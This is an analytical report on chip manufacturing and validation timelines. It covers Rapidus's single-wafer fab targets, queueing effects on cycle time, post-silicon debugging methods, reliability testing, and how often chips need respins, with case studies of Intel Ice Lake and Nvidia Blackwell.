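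Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Large chipmakers already do this for exposure, etching and other precise work, but they still use batches for steps such as oxidation, cleaning and heating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. A furnace may take several lots at once, so the first lot to arrive has to wait for the batch to fill. All the lots then reach the next machine together and queue there. These grouped arrivals raise the arrival variability term in Kingman's formula. Single-wafer machines avoid both delays. They also make smaller lots practical, and in a smaller lot each wafer spends less time waiting for the others.

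*The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a set of slides from a Rapidus executive, includes a simulation of this idea. Compared with a mixed fab, a fab where every machine handles single wafers seems to have a cycle time 40 per cent shorter with lots of 25 wafers and 60 per cent shorter with lots of 13. The slide credits a 2000 conference paper by A. Koike, presumably the man who now runs Rapidus. A 60 per cent cut would reduce 120 days to 48, so the 50-day target may well rest on this simulation. If so, the target is based on a model of the fabs of 25 years ago, when processes had far fewer steps.

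The 15-day target for hot lots is even harder to meet, because it leaves about 22 minutes for each of 1,000 steps, including transport. A small lot could perhaps meet the target if it almost never waited, but slow steps such as atomic layer deposition would take up much of the time.

The main objection is that a machine handling one wafer at a time produces less. Tom's Hardware warns that this makes production more expensive and might even lengthen the cycle time. One reader calculated that an etching bath that treats 24 wafers in 15 minutes would need six hours to treat them one by one. This assumes a single wafer takes as long as a full bath and the fab has only one such machine. Rapidus can use faster single-wafer machines or buy more of them, but it then has to recover the cost. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, describes the service as an express lane for customers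 who pay extra, and says it is unclear whether the model will be economical at large volumes.

Besides shorter cycle time, Rapidus (2025) stresses that the choice lets it adjust the process for individual wafers. More data from each wafer could also help it find the causes of defects sooner. Futurum, an analyst firm, reports in *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* that Rapidus hopes to reach a commercial yield within three to six months of a tape-out, where the industry now takes about a year. This is also a target, but meeting it would help customers even if wafers moved through the fab no faster.

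Rapidus does not seem to have published a measured cycle time for a complete chip. The closest thing is a 2025 transistor test, in which the first lot entered the fab on 16 June and Rapidus had working transistors by 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). The article gives the time as 12 days, but the dates are 24 days apart. A transistor test needs much less wiring than a finished chip.

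In July 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus had not published a yield and that no customer had committed to a large order. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company was having trouble combining the transistors into SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, and that this could delay mass production.

Early cycle times from Rapidus will also be hard to interpret, because a new fab with few orders has short queues whatever kind of machines it uses. Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. Its cycle time once the fab is nearly full will be more useful.

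### Physics, idle capacity and variability

Fab time falls into three categories. Physics and chemistry determine how long films take to grow, resist takes to expose and crystals take to heal, one layer after another. Lots also wait because the fab keeps its expensive machines busy nearly all the time, and an owner can shorten that wait by keeping spare capacity. The rest comes from variability, such as breakdowns, setup changes and lots that arrive in bursts.

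Kingman's formula multiplies utilisation by variability, so we can't say how many days of waiting each one causes, but we can estimate the effect of changing either one. The table assumes a 96-day cycle time, an X-factor of 3 and a utilisation of 90 per cent, and treats the whole fab as one machine.

| Change | Processing | Waiting | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 days | 64 days | 96 days |
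| Half the variability factor | 32 days | 32 days | 64 days |
| Utilisation of 80% | 32 days | 28 days | 60 days |
| Both | 32 days | 14 days | 46 days |

To run at 80 per cent without losing output, the fab would need about an eighth more machines.

Better software can do little to shorten the 32 days of processing. It might help engineers find a process with fewer steps, but they would have to test it on real wafers, and a chip already in the fab would not benefit. Software can add spare capacity only by getting more work out of the same machines. It is mainly useful for reducing variability, by predicting breakdowns, planning maintenance for quiet periods, forming batches sensibly and choosing the next lot for each machine.

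Researchers have mostly tested AI scheduling in simulations. Stöckermann and colleagues, several of them at the chipmaker Infineon, trained a neural network to choose the next lot and tested it on a model of a real fab with more than 1,000 machines. Compared with rules that experts had tuned for that fab, the network reduced the lots' total lateness by up to 4 per cent and raised throughput by up to 1 per cent. On simpler public models, it reduced lateness by more than 10 per cent. The smaller gains are a better guide to what AI would add in a real fab, because real fabs already have well-tuned rules and TSMC already uses AI for scheduling.

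In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain using industry data. Their best AI raised throughput by 18 per cent over a rule that always takes the lot that has waited longest. But choosing the lot with the shortest next step raised it by 14 per cent, and the margins of error overlap. In a public fab model that Stöckermann and colleagues tested, however, this shortest-step rule finished 21 per cent fewer wafers than first come, first served. Yeganeh and colleagues rewarded their AI for completed steps and busy machines, not for short cycle times.

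By Little's law, 1 per cent more throughput with the same number of lots in process would shorten a 96-day cycle time by about one day. If the fab's owner kept output constant and left the extra capacity idle, utilisation would fall from 90 to about 89 per cent, and the 64 days lots spend waiting would shrink by roughly six. An owner with a full order book will probably make more chips instead.

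## Bring-up and validation: what only real chips reveal

Once packaged chips reach the designers, the schedule depends less on factory queues and more on how quickly engineers can find the chip's faults. *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and colleagues, 2017) counts everything from the first chips to the decision to start mass production as post-silicon validation. Companies often set the launch date years ahead, for example to catch a shopping season, so the team may have a fixed number of months before it must judge whether the chip is good enough.

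### From power-on to real workloads

Bring-up begins with a chip on a debug board, which lets engineers set voltages and clocks by hand. They check for short circuits, raise the supply voltages in order, measure how much current the chip draws and confirm that its clocks run at the right frequency. Faults at this stage are especially hard to diagnose because the circuits used to observe the chip's internal state also need power and a clock, so engineers often have to work out the cause from the chip's outward behaviour.

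Next the engineers try the debug port, a few pins through which an outside computer can read and set registers inside the chip. They usually start by reading the chip's identification number. A correct number means that the power, the clock and at least one path through the chip work. They can then load the boot code, the first instructions the chip runs, and step through it.

To get this far, the team switches off as much as it can, including power management, security checks and the normal boot sequence. Finding a stripped-down configuration that starts reliably takes a few days to a week, according to Mishra and colleagues. Turning the disabled features back on one at a time can take several more weeks.

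The engineers also have to get the memory and the links to other chips working. Signals on neighbouring wires arrive at slightly different times, so the chip sends known patterns and adjusts its timing until they come through correctly. Once the memory works, the team can start an operating system. Programmers have usually booted the same system on an emulator by then, so if it fails on the chip, the cause may be a physical fault or something the emulator left out.

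After that, many people can work at once on different boards. Some run tests that an expert wrote for a single feature, and each test may take hours even at full speed. Others run random sequences of instructions, or real software. For a general-purpose chip, compatibility testing commonly covers more than a dozen operating systems, a hundred peripherals and 500 applications. An AI accelerator runs much less varied software, but large numbers of them have to work together.

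The last kind of work is measurement. Transistors vary from chip to chip, so engineers run the same test over a grid of voltages and clock speeds and mark where it passes. They repeat this at different temperatures, on chips from the fast and slow ends of the manufacturing range. If the chip is slower than planned, they look for the signal path that limits its speed. This can mean finding one slow transistor among billions, and the one clock cycle among millions in which its delay causes a failure. To find them, engineers can stretch single clock cycles or disturb individual transistors with a laser and see which change affects the failure.

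Electrical tests use only a few sample chips, but the results have to hold for millions. The usual target before mass production is fewer than 50 defective parts per million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence just by counting failures, a company would have to test about 60,000 chips and find none. Engineers instead measure how far each sample is from failing and estimate the defect rate from the spread of those measurements.

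### Why faults survive until there is a chip

A chip running at 2 GHz completes 2 billion clock cycles a second. The table shows how long that many cycles take on the tools engineers have before tape-out.

| Platform | Cycles per second | One second of chip time | One hour of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation of the whole chip | 1,000 | 23 days | 228 years |
| Slower emulator | 1 million | 33 minutes | 83 days |
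| Fast emulator | 50 million | 40 seconds | 40 hours |
| Finished chip | 2 billion | 1 second | 1 hour |

The fast emulator's speed comes from Wong and colleagues (2026). The other speeds are round numbers, but they fit the older tutorial by Mishra and colleagues fairly well. Mishra and colleagues report that an operating system that boots in seconds on a chip takes a few hours on an emulator. If the boot takes five seconds on the chip and three hours on the emulator, the emulator runs at about 0.9 million cycles a second. They also report that emulators run at 100 to 1,000 times the speed of simulation, so the simulator would run at 900 to 9,000 cycles a second.

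Some published figures differ from these. The tutorial also describes simulation as about a billion times slower than the chip, or two cycles a second, which contradicts its own estimate that one second of chip time takes days or weeks to simulate. At the other extreme, Wong and colleagues report that their 50 MHz emulator is 1,000 times faster than simulation, which would put simulation at 50,000 cycles a second. That speed is probably realistic only for smaller designs, and even at that speed, one second of chip time would take 11 hours to simulate.

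An emulator running continuously at 50 MHz for six months completes as many cycles as one finished chip does in four and a half days, which is why rare faults survive testing before fabrication. Suppose two blocks of a chip each send a message to a third in the same cycle, when the third's queue has only one free slot. One message is lost and the system crashes. If this happens once in 100 trillion cycles, a single simulator would need more than 3,000 years to reach it and a fast emulator 23 days. One chip would reach it in 14 hours, and a hundred chips in about eight minutes. A customer with 10,000 chips would see a crash every five seconds.

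The comparison slightly understates what simulation can do. A company can run 10,000 simulations in parallel, which cuts 3,000 years to about four months. Verification engineers also aim tests at awkward coincidences rather than waiting for them to occur by chance. They catch nearly all bugs this way. Only about 1 per cent of the bugs IBM found in its POWER8 server processor turned up after the chips came back. But engineers can't aim a test at a coincidence nobody has thought of, and some faults appear only after real software has run for a long time.

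### What emulation moves ahead of first silicon

Besides giving programmers a head start, emulation lets the bring-up team rehearse. IBM's engineers started preparing for POWER8 when the company had settled only the main features of the design. They later practised the whole start-up sequence on an accelerator, a machine for running chip designs. They also tested the tools that would collect data from the real chip, which let them look for mistakes in those tools before bring-up. Mishra and colleagues note that engineers quite often trace a failure in the lab to the debugging software rather than the chip.

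The team also ran its planned test programs on the accelerator, adding monitors to the design to record whether each test reached its intended situation. The monitors would have taken too much area and power in the real chip. The monitors' results helped the team choose the best tests for the few chips it would have at first. These rehearsals also exposed about 1 per cent of the bugs IBM found before manufacture.

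Emulators have grown along with chips. The largest emulator from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, can hold 48 billion logic gates, according to Wong and colleagues. A cheaper option for smaller designs is a prototype made from a few FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire by loading a file. Prototypes are usually faster than emulators but show less of what happens inside the design.

Both kinds of machine run the chip's logic on different circuits, so they can't show whether the physical chip's supply voltage sags when a large block of arithmetic units switches on, whether two wires interfere with each other or whether a path becomes too slow when the chip heats up. They also replace analogue parts, such as the circuits that drive fast links, with simplified digital models. Better emulation can therefore catch software problems and logic bugs before first silicon, but most of the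 electrical work must still be done afterwards.

### Seeing inside a running chip

A simulator is slow, but it can show the value of any signal in the design at any moment. An FPGA prototype shows a few thousand signals, which engineers must choose in advance, and changing the selection can take several hours. In a finished chip, engineers can watch only about a hundred to a few hundred of the millions or billions of signals at a time.

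A trace buffer is a small memory on the chip that records selected signals at every clock cycle. It is needed because the debug port is far too slow to send the values out while the chip is running. A typical buffer holds 128 signals for 2,048 cycles, which is about one microsecond at 2 GHz. Before tape-out, when they don't yet know what the bugs will be, the designers have to decide which signals can reach the buffer. If they leave out an important one, they can add it only by making new chips. Circuits for testing and debugging already take up 20 per cent or more of the silicon in some designs.

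Engineers can deduce some of the missing values. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so a recorded output of 1 reveals every input. In a small example circuit from the tutorial, recording two signals for five cycles gives ten values, from which an engineer can work out 16 more. Researchers often rank choices of signals by how many values they reveal, but Mishra and colleagues knew of no company that had reported using that measure. It treats all signals as equally useful, while an engineer looking for a particular fault needs specific signals. Companies mostly rely on their designers' experience to choose signals.

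Another method is to repeat the failure and record a different microsecond each time. POWER8 had a special mode that made every run of a test identical, cycle by cycle, so engineers could stop the recording at a different point in each run and join the pieces. Covering a million cycles with a 2,048-cycle buffer would take almost 500 runs.

That may still not reach back far enough. If a bug stores a wrong number in memory, nothing visible happens until the program reads that number. This may be a billion cycles later, or half a second at 2 GHz, and by then the buffer will have overwritten its microsecond of history about 500,000 times.

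Quick Error Detection (QED) shortens this gap by changing the test program. In the simplest case, it adds a read immediately after each write, so a wrong value shows up at once. Other versions repeat a calculation using different registers and compare the results. The changes need no special circuits on the chip, but the extra instructions lengthen the test and alter its timing, which could hide a bug that depends on an exact sequence of events.

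Lin (2015), in *QED Post-Silicon Validation and Debug*, tested QED on commercial hardware and on simulated versions of bugs from commercial chips. The gap between an error and a visible failure, which could be billions of cycles without QED, usually fell to under 1,000, short enough for a 2,048-cycle buffer to still contain the cause. At best, QED also caught four times as many bugs.

A further version, Symbolic QED, uses mathematical proof software to search for a short sequence of instructions that exposes the bug and to narrow down which block contains it. For most of the logic bugs that Lin tried, this took less than seven hours, compared with days, weeks or months of manual work. Software can therefore do much of the work of tracing a bug. But the design had 500 million transistors, a tenth as many as POWER8, and the bugs were copies of known ones, so the gain will probably be smaller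 for an unknown fault in a larger chip.

### From a failure to its cause

When a test fails in the lab, engineers first check the board, the power supply and the settings, then try to reproduce the failure. This can be difficult because a fault may appear only at a certain temperature or voltage, or when several blocks act together. Running the same test on another chip can show whether the first one has a manufacturing defect.

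If the fault is in the logic, the engineers try to recreate it on a simulator or emulator, where they can see more signals. A second of chip time may take weeks to simulate, so rather than repeat the whole run, they look for a much shorter test that triggers the same fault. Mishra and colleagues describe this search as most of the creative work in validation.

The team also needs a workaround long before it has a corrected chip. A company can't make new chips for every bug, so the engineers have to avoid the first one, for example by switching off a feature, while they look for others. A poor workaround may hide a second bug until the next version of the chip.

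IBM recorded how long it took to trace each POWER8 bug from the first failure to its root cause:

| Severity of bug | Average time | 90 per cent traced within |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 days | 12 days |
| Medium | 10 days | 20 days |
| Low | 10 days | 22 days |

The serious bugs were quicker to trace, probably because experienced engineers recognised them early and worked on them first. The tutorial, two of whose authors work at IBM, describes this bring-up as very successful, so other projects may well be slower.

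Tracing bugs was only part of the delay. The team spent much of the first two months dealing with unstable hardware and identifying which chips worked properly, and it found only half the bugs in the first three months. Even if the engineers had understood every bug the moment it appeared, they would still have needed more than three months of testing to find them all. Quick diagnosis can speed up the search a little, because an unsolved failure may block other tests.

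To make bugs appear sooner, IBM also built small circuits into POWER8 that triggered rare events at random, such as throwing away partly finished instructions. These circuits put the processor into difficult situations that test programs would otherwise have had to create. Running more chips in parallel also helps, if the fab has delivered enough good ones.

### AI-assisted debugging

The most recent evidence on AI in this work is a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of the survey's 604 participants in 2026 used AI beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly across their verification work. Debugging and finding root causes were among the leading uses, and faster debugging was among the most commonly reported benefits. The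 main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

The survey shows that engineers already use AI to find bugs, but it doesn't measure how much time this saves. Participants reported on their own projects, the definition of AI included older machine-learning methods, and Siemens has a commercial interest in the results. The questions were about functional verification, most of which happens before tape-out, and measurements from bring-up labs are hard to find.

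AI could plausibly help with much of the work of finding a POWER8 bug's root cause, which took ten days on average. A model can read logs, group failures that seem to have the same cause and write shorter tests to reproduce them. If it cut the average to two days, engineers would find the root cause of a bug about eight days sooner on average. They work on many bugs at once, so the schedule would shrink by less than eight days times the number of bugs. The test runs that find the bugs would also take as long as before, unless AI designed better tests.

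Better tests before tape-out might save more time. A bug that engineers catch in simulation takes up no time in the lab and can't hide another bug there. Engineers would still need real chips to find electrical faults.

### Reliability tests

A company also needs evidence that the chip will keep working for years. In a high-temperature operating life test, engineers run a sample of chips in an oven, usually at raised voltage, and check them for failures. The industry body JEDEC sets qualification standards, and the duration people usually quote is 1,000 hours (almost six weeks) at a chip temperature of at least 125°C. Wong and colleagues give a shorter 72 to 168 hours on average and reserve 1,000 hours for demanding uses such as cars and aircraft. Their figures may partly reflect burn-in, a similar but shorter treatment that makes weak production chips fail before the company sells them.

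The test compresses years into weeks because heat speeds up many kinds of wear. Engineers usually estimate the acceleration with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the wear depends on heat. The next table uses E = 0.7 electronvolts, a common textbook value, and a test at 125°C.

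| Chip temperature in use | Acceleration | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 55°C | 78 times | 8.9 years |
| 70°C | 26 times | 3.0 years |
| 85°C | 10 times | 1.1 years |

A hotter test takes less time. At 150°C, 300 hours would cause about as much wear as 1,000 hours at 125°C, and a higher voltage would speed up some kinds of wear further. But if the conditions are too harsh, the chip stops working or fails in ways it never would in normal use. A test can't speed up wear as much for an AI accelerator that already runs hot as for a household device that runs cool. The effect of heat also depends on the kind of wear, because different kinds have different activation energies.

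Testing how chips age is the clearest case of serial latency after first silicon. Testing 1,000 chips for one hour gives the same total operating time as testing one chip for 1,000 hours, but no chip runs for more than an hour. Testing more chips helps engineers estimate how often chips fail early, but not what happens to them after long use.

The six weeks don't necessarily delay the launch, because the company can start the test as soon as it has enough working chips and continue validation while it runs. The test can delay the launch if it starts late, if a chip fails, or if a corrected version needs its own test near the end.

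### Intel's Ice Lake server chip

Intel's Ice Lake server processor shows how long the whole period can last. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) dates its first power-on to December 2018 and its launch to April 2021, 28 months later, and attributes the length mainly to poor verification and validation. Intel doesn't seem to have confirmed the power-on date, but the date is consistent with the company presenting the chip at a trade show in January 2019, as reported in ServerWatch's *Intel Showcases Ice Lake 10nm Silicon Innovation* (2019).

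Intel had planned for most of this 28-month gap. In July 2018, before the first chip had powered on, AnandTech's *Intel 10nm Production Update* (2018) reported that the server version might reach the market in the third or fourth quarter of 2020, which would have been 19 to 24 months after power-on. It launched four to nine months later than that, so at least two thirds of the gap was in the schedule before anyone could have found a fault in a real chip.

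Some of the planned time must have been for validation, but Intel was also having trouble with its new 10nm process. HotHardware's *Intel's First 10nm Ice Lake-SP Xeon Chips Arriving In 2020* noted that even consumer systems with the new chips would not ship until late 2019. According to AnandTech's *Intel Starts Qualification of Ice Lake CPUs*, Intel intended the server parts to follow within 12 months of the laptop parts, and in 2019 it hinted at a launch before the last quarter of 2020. A server processor is much larger than a laptop chip, so a defect is more likely to ruin it, and the process must produce fewer defects before production makes sense. Even a flawless design would probably have had to wait until 2020 for the process to improve.

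Validation is a more convincing explanation for the last part of the delay. In early 2020 Intel still expected a launch late that year, with some models following in early 2021. ServeTheHome's *Intel Ice Lake Xeon Now in Production* reports that a late revision of the silicon then pushed final production into the first quarter of 2021. Shilov explained at the time, in *Intel's Xeon Scalable 'Ice Lake-SP' Volume Ramp Delayed to Q1 2021*, that Intel's partners also had to finish their own qualification before Intel would increase production. Intel described the first quarter as the start of the volume ramp, while SemiAnalysis puts the ramp in the second half of the year.

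The best estimate of the time spent on validation and the correction that followed is probably a little over a year, from late 2019, when the laptop chips were due to ship, to early 2021. This includes the wait for corrected chips, of which Intel needed six versions. Counting only the slip that ServeTheHome ties to the late revision gives about three months. Counting everything from power-on to production gives about two years, but that includes the time Intel spent improving its process.

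SemiAnalysis contrasts Intel with Nvidia, which in many cases takes less than a year. One reader of the article objected that Intel's next server processor, Sapphire Rapids, had many more kinds of specialised unit than Nvidia's A100 graphics processor, and so was harder to verify. An AI accelerator is closer to the A100, because both repeat the same units many times, so its designers can reasonably hope for a shorter validation than Ice Lake's.

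## Respins: how often they happen and what they add

When engineers find a fault in a manufactured chip, the company can accept it, work around it in software, change only the wiring or replace the whole mask set. Only the last two require a respin, which takes about three to six months. In a 2026 industry survey, 5 per cent of participants on chip projects reported going to production without a respin. The average project probably needs about two, which add between five months and a little over a year of waiting.

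### Accepting a fault or working around it

Nearly all complex chips go on sale with faults, as Tom's Hardware points out, and their makers deal with these through firmware, drivers and other software. Processor makers can also patch the microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out the more complicated instructions.

Suppose again that two blocks each send a message to a third when its queue has only one free slot. If the designers made the minimum number of free slots adjustable, new firmware could make both senders wait until at least two are free, which would prevent the crash but slow the chip slightly.

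Whether a fault is worth a respin depends partly on who will use the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Matt Graham of Cadence said every company that builds whole systems has told him at some point, "If we can fix it in software, it's not a bug." Such a company controls the software on its chip and can make sure it avoids the fault, while a company that sells chips to others has to expect any program its customers might write. Many AI accelerators go into their designers' own data centres, so they can probably reach production with faults that would force a respin of a processor for general sale.

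Software may be unable to close a security hole in a chip, and it can't speed up a circuit that is too slow for its clock. The first instructions a chip runs are often built permanently into the silicon, so even a programming mistake in them can require new masks.

### Changing only the wiring

The fab makes a chip's transistors first and then adds the wiring above them layer by layer. If a fix needs no new transistors, the company can reuse the masks for the lower layers. Engineers call such a fix a metal-only change.

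The spare gates that designers place in the layout make many more corrections possible this way. Suppose a block accepts a message even when its queue is full. The designers could add an AND gate that passes the "accept" signal only when a second signal shows there is room. A new gate would need new transistors, but if there is an unused AND gate nearby, the new masks only have to connect its inputs and output. If the nearest one is too far away, the signal may arrive late. Spare gates also can't supply a larger memory or a redesigned circuit for a fast link.

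A metal-only change is also faster if the company has asked the fab to hold some of the first wafers before adding the wiring, much as Pericom did with its simple chips. These wafers already have their transistors, so the fab can finish them using the corrected masks. But the company has to choose the stopping point before it knows what the faults are. Stopping earlier allows more kinds of correction but leaves more processing to do. The stored wafers are useless if the fault is in the transistors.

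The table shows the estimated time from releasing a correction to receiving packaged chips. The estimates use the earlier fast and middle cases for an accelerator with 80 mask layers, half of which are assumed to be wiring.

| Correction | Layers still to process | Fast | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask set | 80 | 127 days | 184 days |
| All the wiring | 40 | 95 days | 136 days |
| Upper wiring only | 20 | 79 days | 112 days |

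Skipping half the layers saves only about a quarter of the time, because testing and packaging take as long as before. The saving would be larger for a chip with a simple package.

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that new masks, wafers and packaging for a revision take a few months, which fits these estimates. Finding the fault, designing the correction, repeating the sign-off checks and testing the new chips take additional time.

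### What new masks cost

Mask prices have risen steeply with each process generation. In mid-2022 SemiAnalysis put a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90nm to 45nm, more than $1 million at 28nm and more than $10 million at 7nm, and expected about $40 million at 3nm. Harry Foster, who runs the Siemens survey, wrote in the company's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (September 2025) that a 3nm set costs tens of millions of dollars, which agrees with Wong and colleagues. All of these are round numbers from sources outside the foundries.

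A metal-only change costs less because the company buys fewer masks. If a $40 million set had 80 equally priced masks, replacing ten would cost $5 million. The actual cost would probably be higher because, according to SemiAnalysis, corrections generally affect the critical layers, whose masks are the most expensive.

One reader of that article argued that even this overstates the cost, because a correction normally leaves 99 per cent of a mask unchanged. This is a fair point about the engineering work, as software can reuse most of the earlier optical corrections. But the mask shop can't add a wire to the old plate. It has to write the whole pattern on a new blank and inspect it, which takes about as long as it did the first time.

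How much the cost of new masks matters depends on the company. SemiAnalysis knew of several start-ups that had developed 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million in total, including software. Another $10 million mask set would add 13 to 20 per cent to that. For Intel, which sells huge numbers of each chip, SemiAnalysis considered the delay far more damaging than the cost of the masks.

### How often chips need a respin

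The best-known figures on respins come from a survey that Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group conduct every two years. It measures first-silicon success as the share of chip projects that reach production on the first spin (pass through manufacturing).

| Year | Participants | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% |

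The participant numbers include people who work on designs for reprogrammable FPGAs, but the success rates exclude them. In 2026, 320 of the 604 participants worked on chip projects, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The 32 per cent figure comes from Semiconductor Engineering, and the latest figure comes from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The rate had stayed near 30 per cent for about 20 years before 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, an article on the 2022 results.

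The figures in the table aren't fully comparable across years because the survey changed how it recruited participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including members of Verification Academy, its own training site. Since 2024 a sample provider has found the participants and checked their experience. The new method seems to reach more people who are responsible for whole systems, and they may know of respins that a verification engineer would not report. The drop from 24 to 14.4 per cent could therefore come partly from asking different people.

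The drop from 14.4 to 5 per cent is a better comparison because the recruitment method was the same. Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, but a random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A change in the kinds of project might explain some of it, because processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators are hard to verify and were especially well represented in 2026. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers, while no question in 2026 had more than about 10 per cent missing.

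Siemens also has an interest in reporting a low success rate. Foster's 2025 article used the 14 per cent result to argue for more thorough verification, and ended by recommending a Siemens product. The company took some care to avoid bias in the earlier rounds. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2022) states that Siemens left its sales teams' customer list out of the 2022 sample. Foster also writes that the 2026 study doesn't establish that AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor lowered the success rate.

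The 5 per cent figure is thus reasonable evidence that most complex chips now need a respin, but it is a poor estimate of the odds for any particular chip. It also covers very different products, and an experienced accelerator team may do much better than a company designing its first chip.

### Why chips need respins

Logic and functional errors are still the most common cause of respins. In 2022 they ranked ahead of problems with analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, according to SemiWiki. By 2024 their share was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were becoming more common, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*. Participants could name several causes for one respin, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

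Analogue faults occur on older processes as well as advanced ones. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a respin because of analogue circuits. Only about 16 per cent of the analogue cases came from processes at 7nm or below. Many of the small designs were probably sensor chips, which have little in common with an AI accelerator.

In the 2022 survey, plain design errors were the most common cause of logic errors, and many participants also blamed specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. Two people at Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, put more weight on specifications. Arturo Salz told Semiconductor Engineering that specification problems caused "something like 60-plus percent" of respins. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister attributed 70 per cent to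 design errors that followed from changes in the specification. Both figures seem to combine categories that are separate in the survey.

Faster simulation does little to catch misread specifications. If the people who wrote the design and the reference model misread the specification in the same way, every test passes. The mistake may appear only when somebody runs the intended software on an emulator or the chip itself.

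### How many respins to expect

If each pass had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the average project would need 1/0.05 = 20 passes. The 19 respins would take almost five years, even at three months each. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) uses "7 spins or more" as the highest category in its chart of spins, so an average of 20 is hardly credible.

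The formula fails because it assumes that every pass has the same chance of success. The second version has a much better chance than the first because the engineers have removed the faults they found in the first chips. According to Siemens, the 2018 survey showed that success on the first spin had become less common and success on the second more common. At the survey's success rates, this could not happen if every pass had the same chance.

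The average number of respins is the sum of the chances of needing at least one, at least two, at least three and so on:

average respins = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

The first term is 0.95, so the average would be 0.95 respins even if every chip's second version had worked. Siemens' public summary of the 2026 results gives no figures for the later terms, only that the "overwhelming majority" of respondents reported multiple spins. A simple model can estimate those terms.

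Suppose that a design has m serious faults on average at tape-out and that their number varies randomly from project to project (a Poisson distribution). The chance of having none is then exp(−m). To make this 5 per cent, m has to be 3. Suppose also that each respin removes a share c of the remaining faults. The chance that a project needs more than k respins is:

P(more than k) = 1 − exp[−m(1 − c)<sup>k</sup>]

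The next table gives the resulting distribution of spins for three values of c, with three to six months for each respin.

| Faults removed by each respin | 1 spin | 2 spins | 3 spins | 4 or more | Average respins | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 69% | 23% | 3% | 1.2 | 4–7 months |
| 75% | 5% | 42% | 36% | 17% | 1.7 | 5–10 months |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 25% | 53% | 2.9 | 9–18 months |

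Schirrmeister's remark about the 2024 survey that "50% do a second round" suggests which row is the most realistic. He could have meant that half of all projects succeeded on the second spin, that half of the projects with a respin needed another, or that half of all projects needed a second respin. With first-silicon success at 14.4 per cent, these readings imply that each respin removed 77, 71 or 64 per cent of the faults, respectively. If the same range held in 2026, the average project needed 1.6 to 2.1 respins and waited 5 to 13 months for them. These estimates rest on a loose remark in an interview, so the uncertainty is larger than the range suggests.

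The recent drop in first-silicon success also looks less dramatic in the model. Success falls from 14.4 to 5 per cent if the average number of serious faults at tape-out rises from just 1.9 to 3. If each respin removes 75 per cent of the faults, the average number of respins rises from 1.4 to 1.7, which adds one to two months.

A team that waits longer to order a respin can fix more faults with it. IBM found only half of POWER8's bugs in the first three months. If another team found its serious faults at the same rate and ordered corrected chips after three months, it would be in the bottom row of the table. If it kept testing until it had found 90 per cent of them, it would need fewer respins but would order the first one later. Many teams avoid this choice by continuing to test the old chips while the fab makes the new ones, then ordering another stepping to fix the faults they find.

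The model leaves out two problems that would increase the number of respins. A correction can introduce a new fault, and a serious fault can block the tests that would have found others. However, the added wait does not always delay the launch, because programmers and system builders can often keep working with the faulty chips.

### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

Nvidia announced its Blackwell graphics processors in March 2024. According to Quartz, chief executive Jensen Huang promised second-quarter shipments on the company's first-quarter earnings call. In early August the press reported a delay of three months or more. CRN's *Nvidia* cites a report that the first Blackwell processor had slipped from the third quarter to the fourth.

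Nvidia confirmed the technical problem on 28 August. Chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote that the company had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (quoted in The Next Platform, 2024). Customers had received samples in Nvidia's fiscal second quarter, and production would start to increase in the fourth, which ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025.

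Huang told analysts that the change had not altered what the chip does. In October he said, "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," according to TechCentral. He said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault and credited TSMC with helping to fix it.

A fault that lowers yield leaves a company more choice than one that makes chips crash. Chips that pass their tests still work, so Nvidia could in principle have accepted the low yield and paid for more wafers. But wafers and packaging capacity were limited, and Quartz reported that demand was well above supply, so the company had a strong reason to get more working chips from each wafer.

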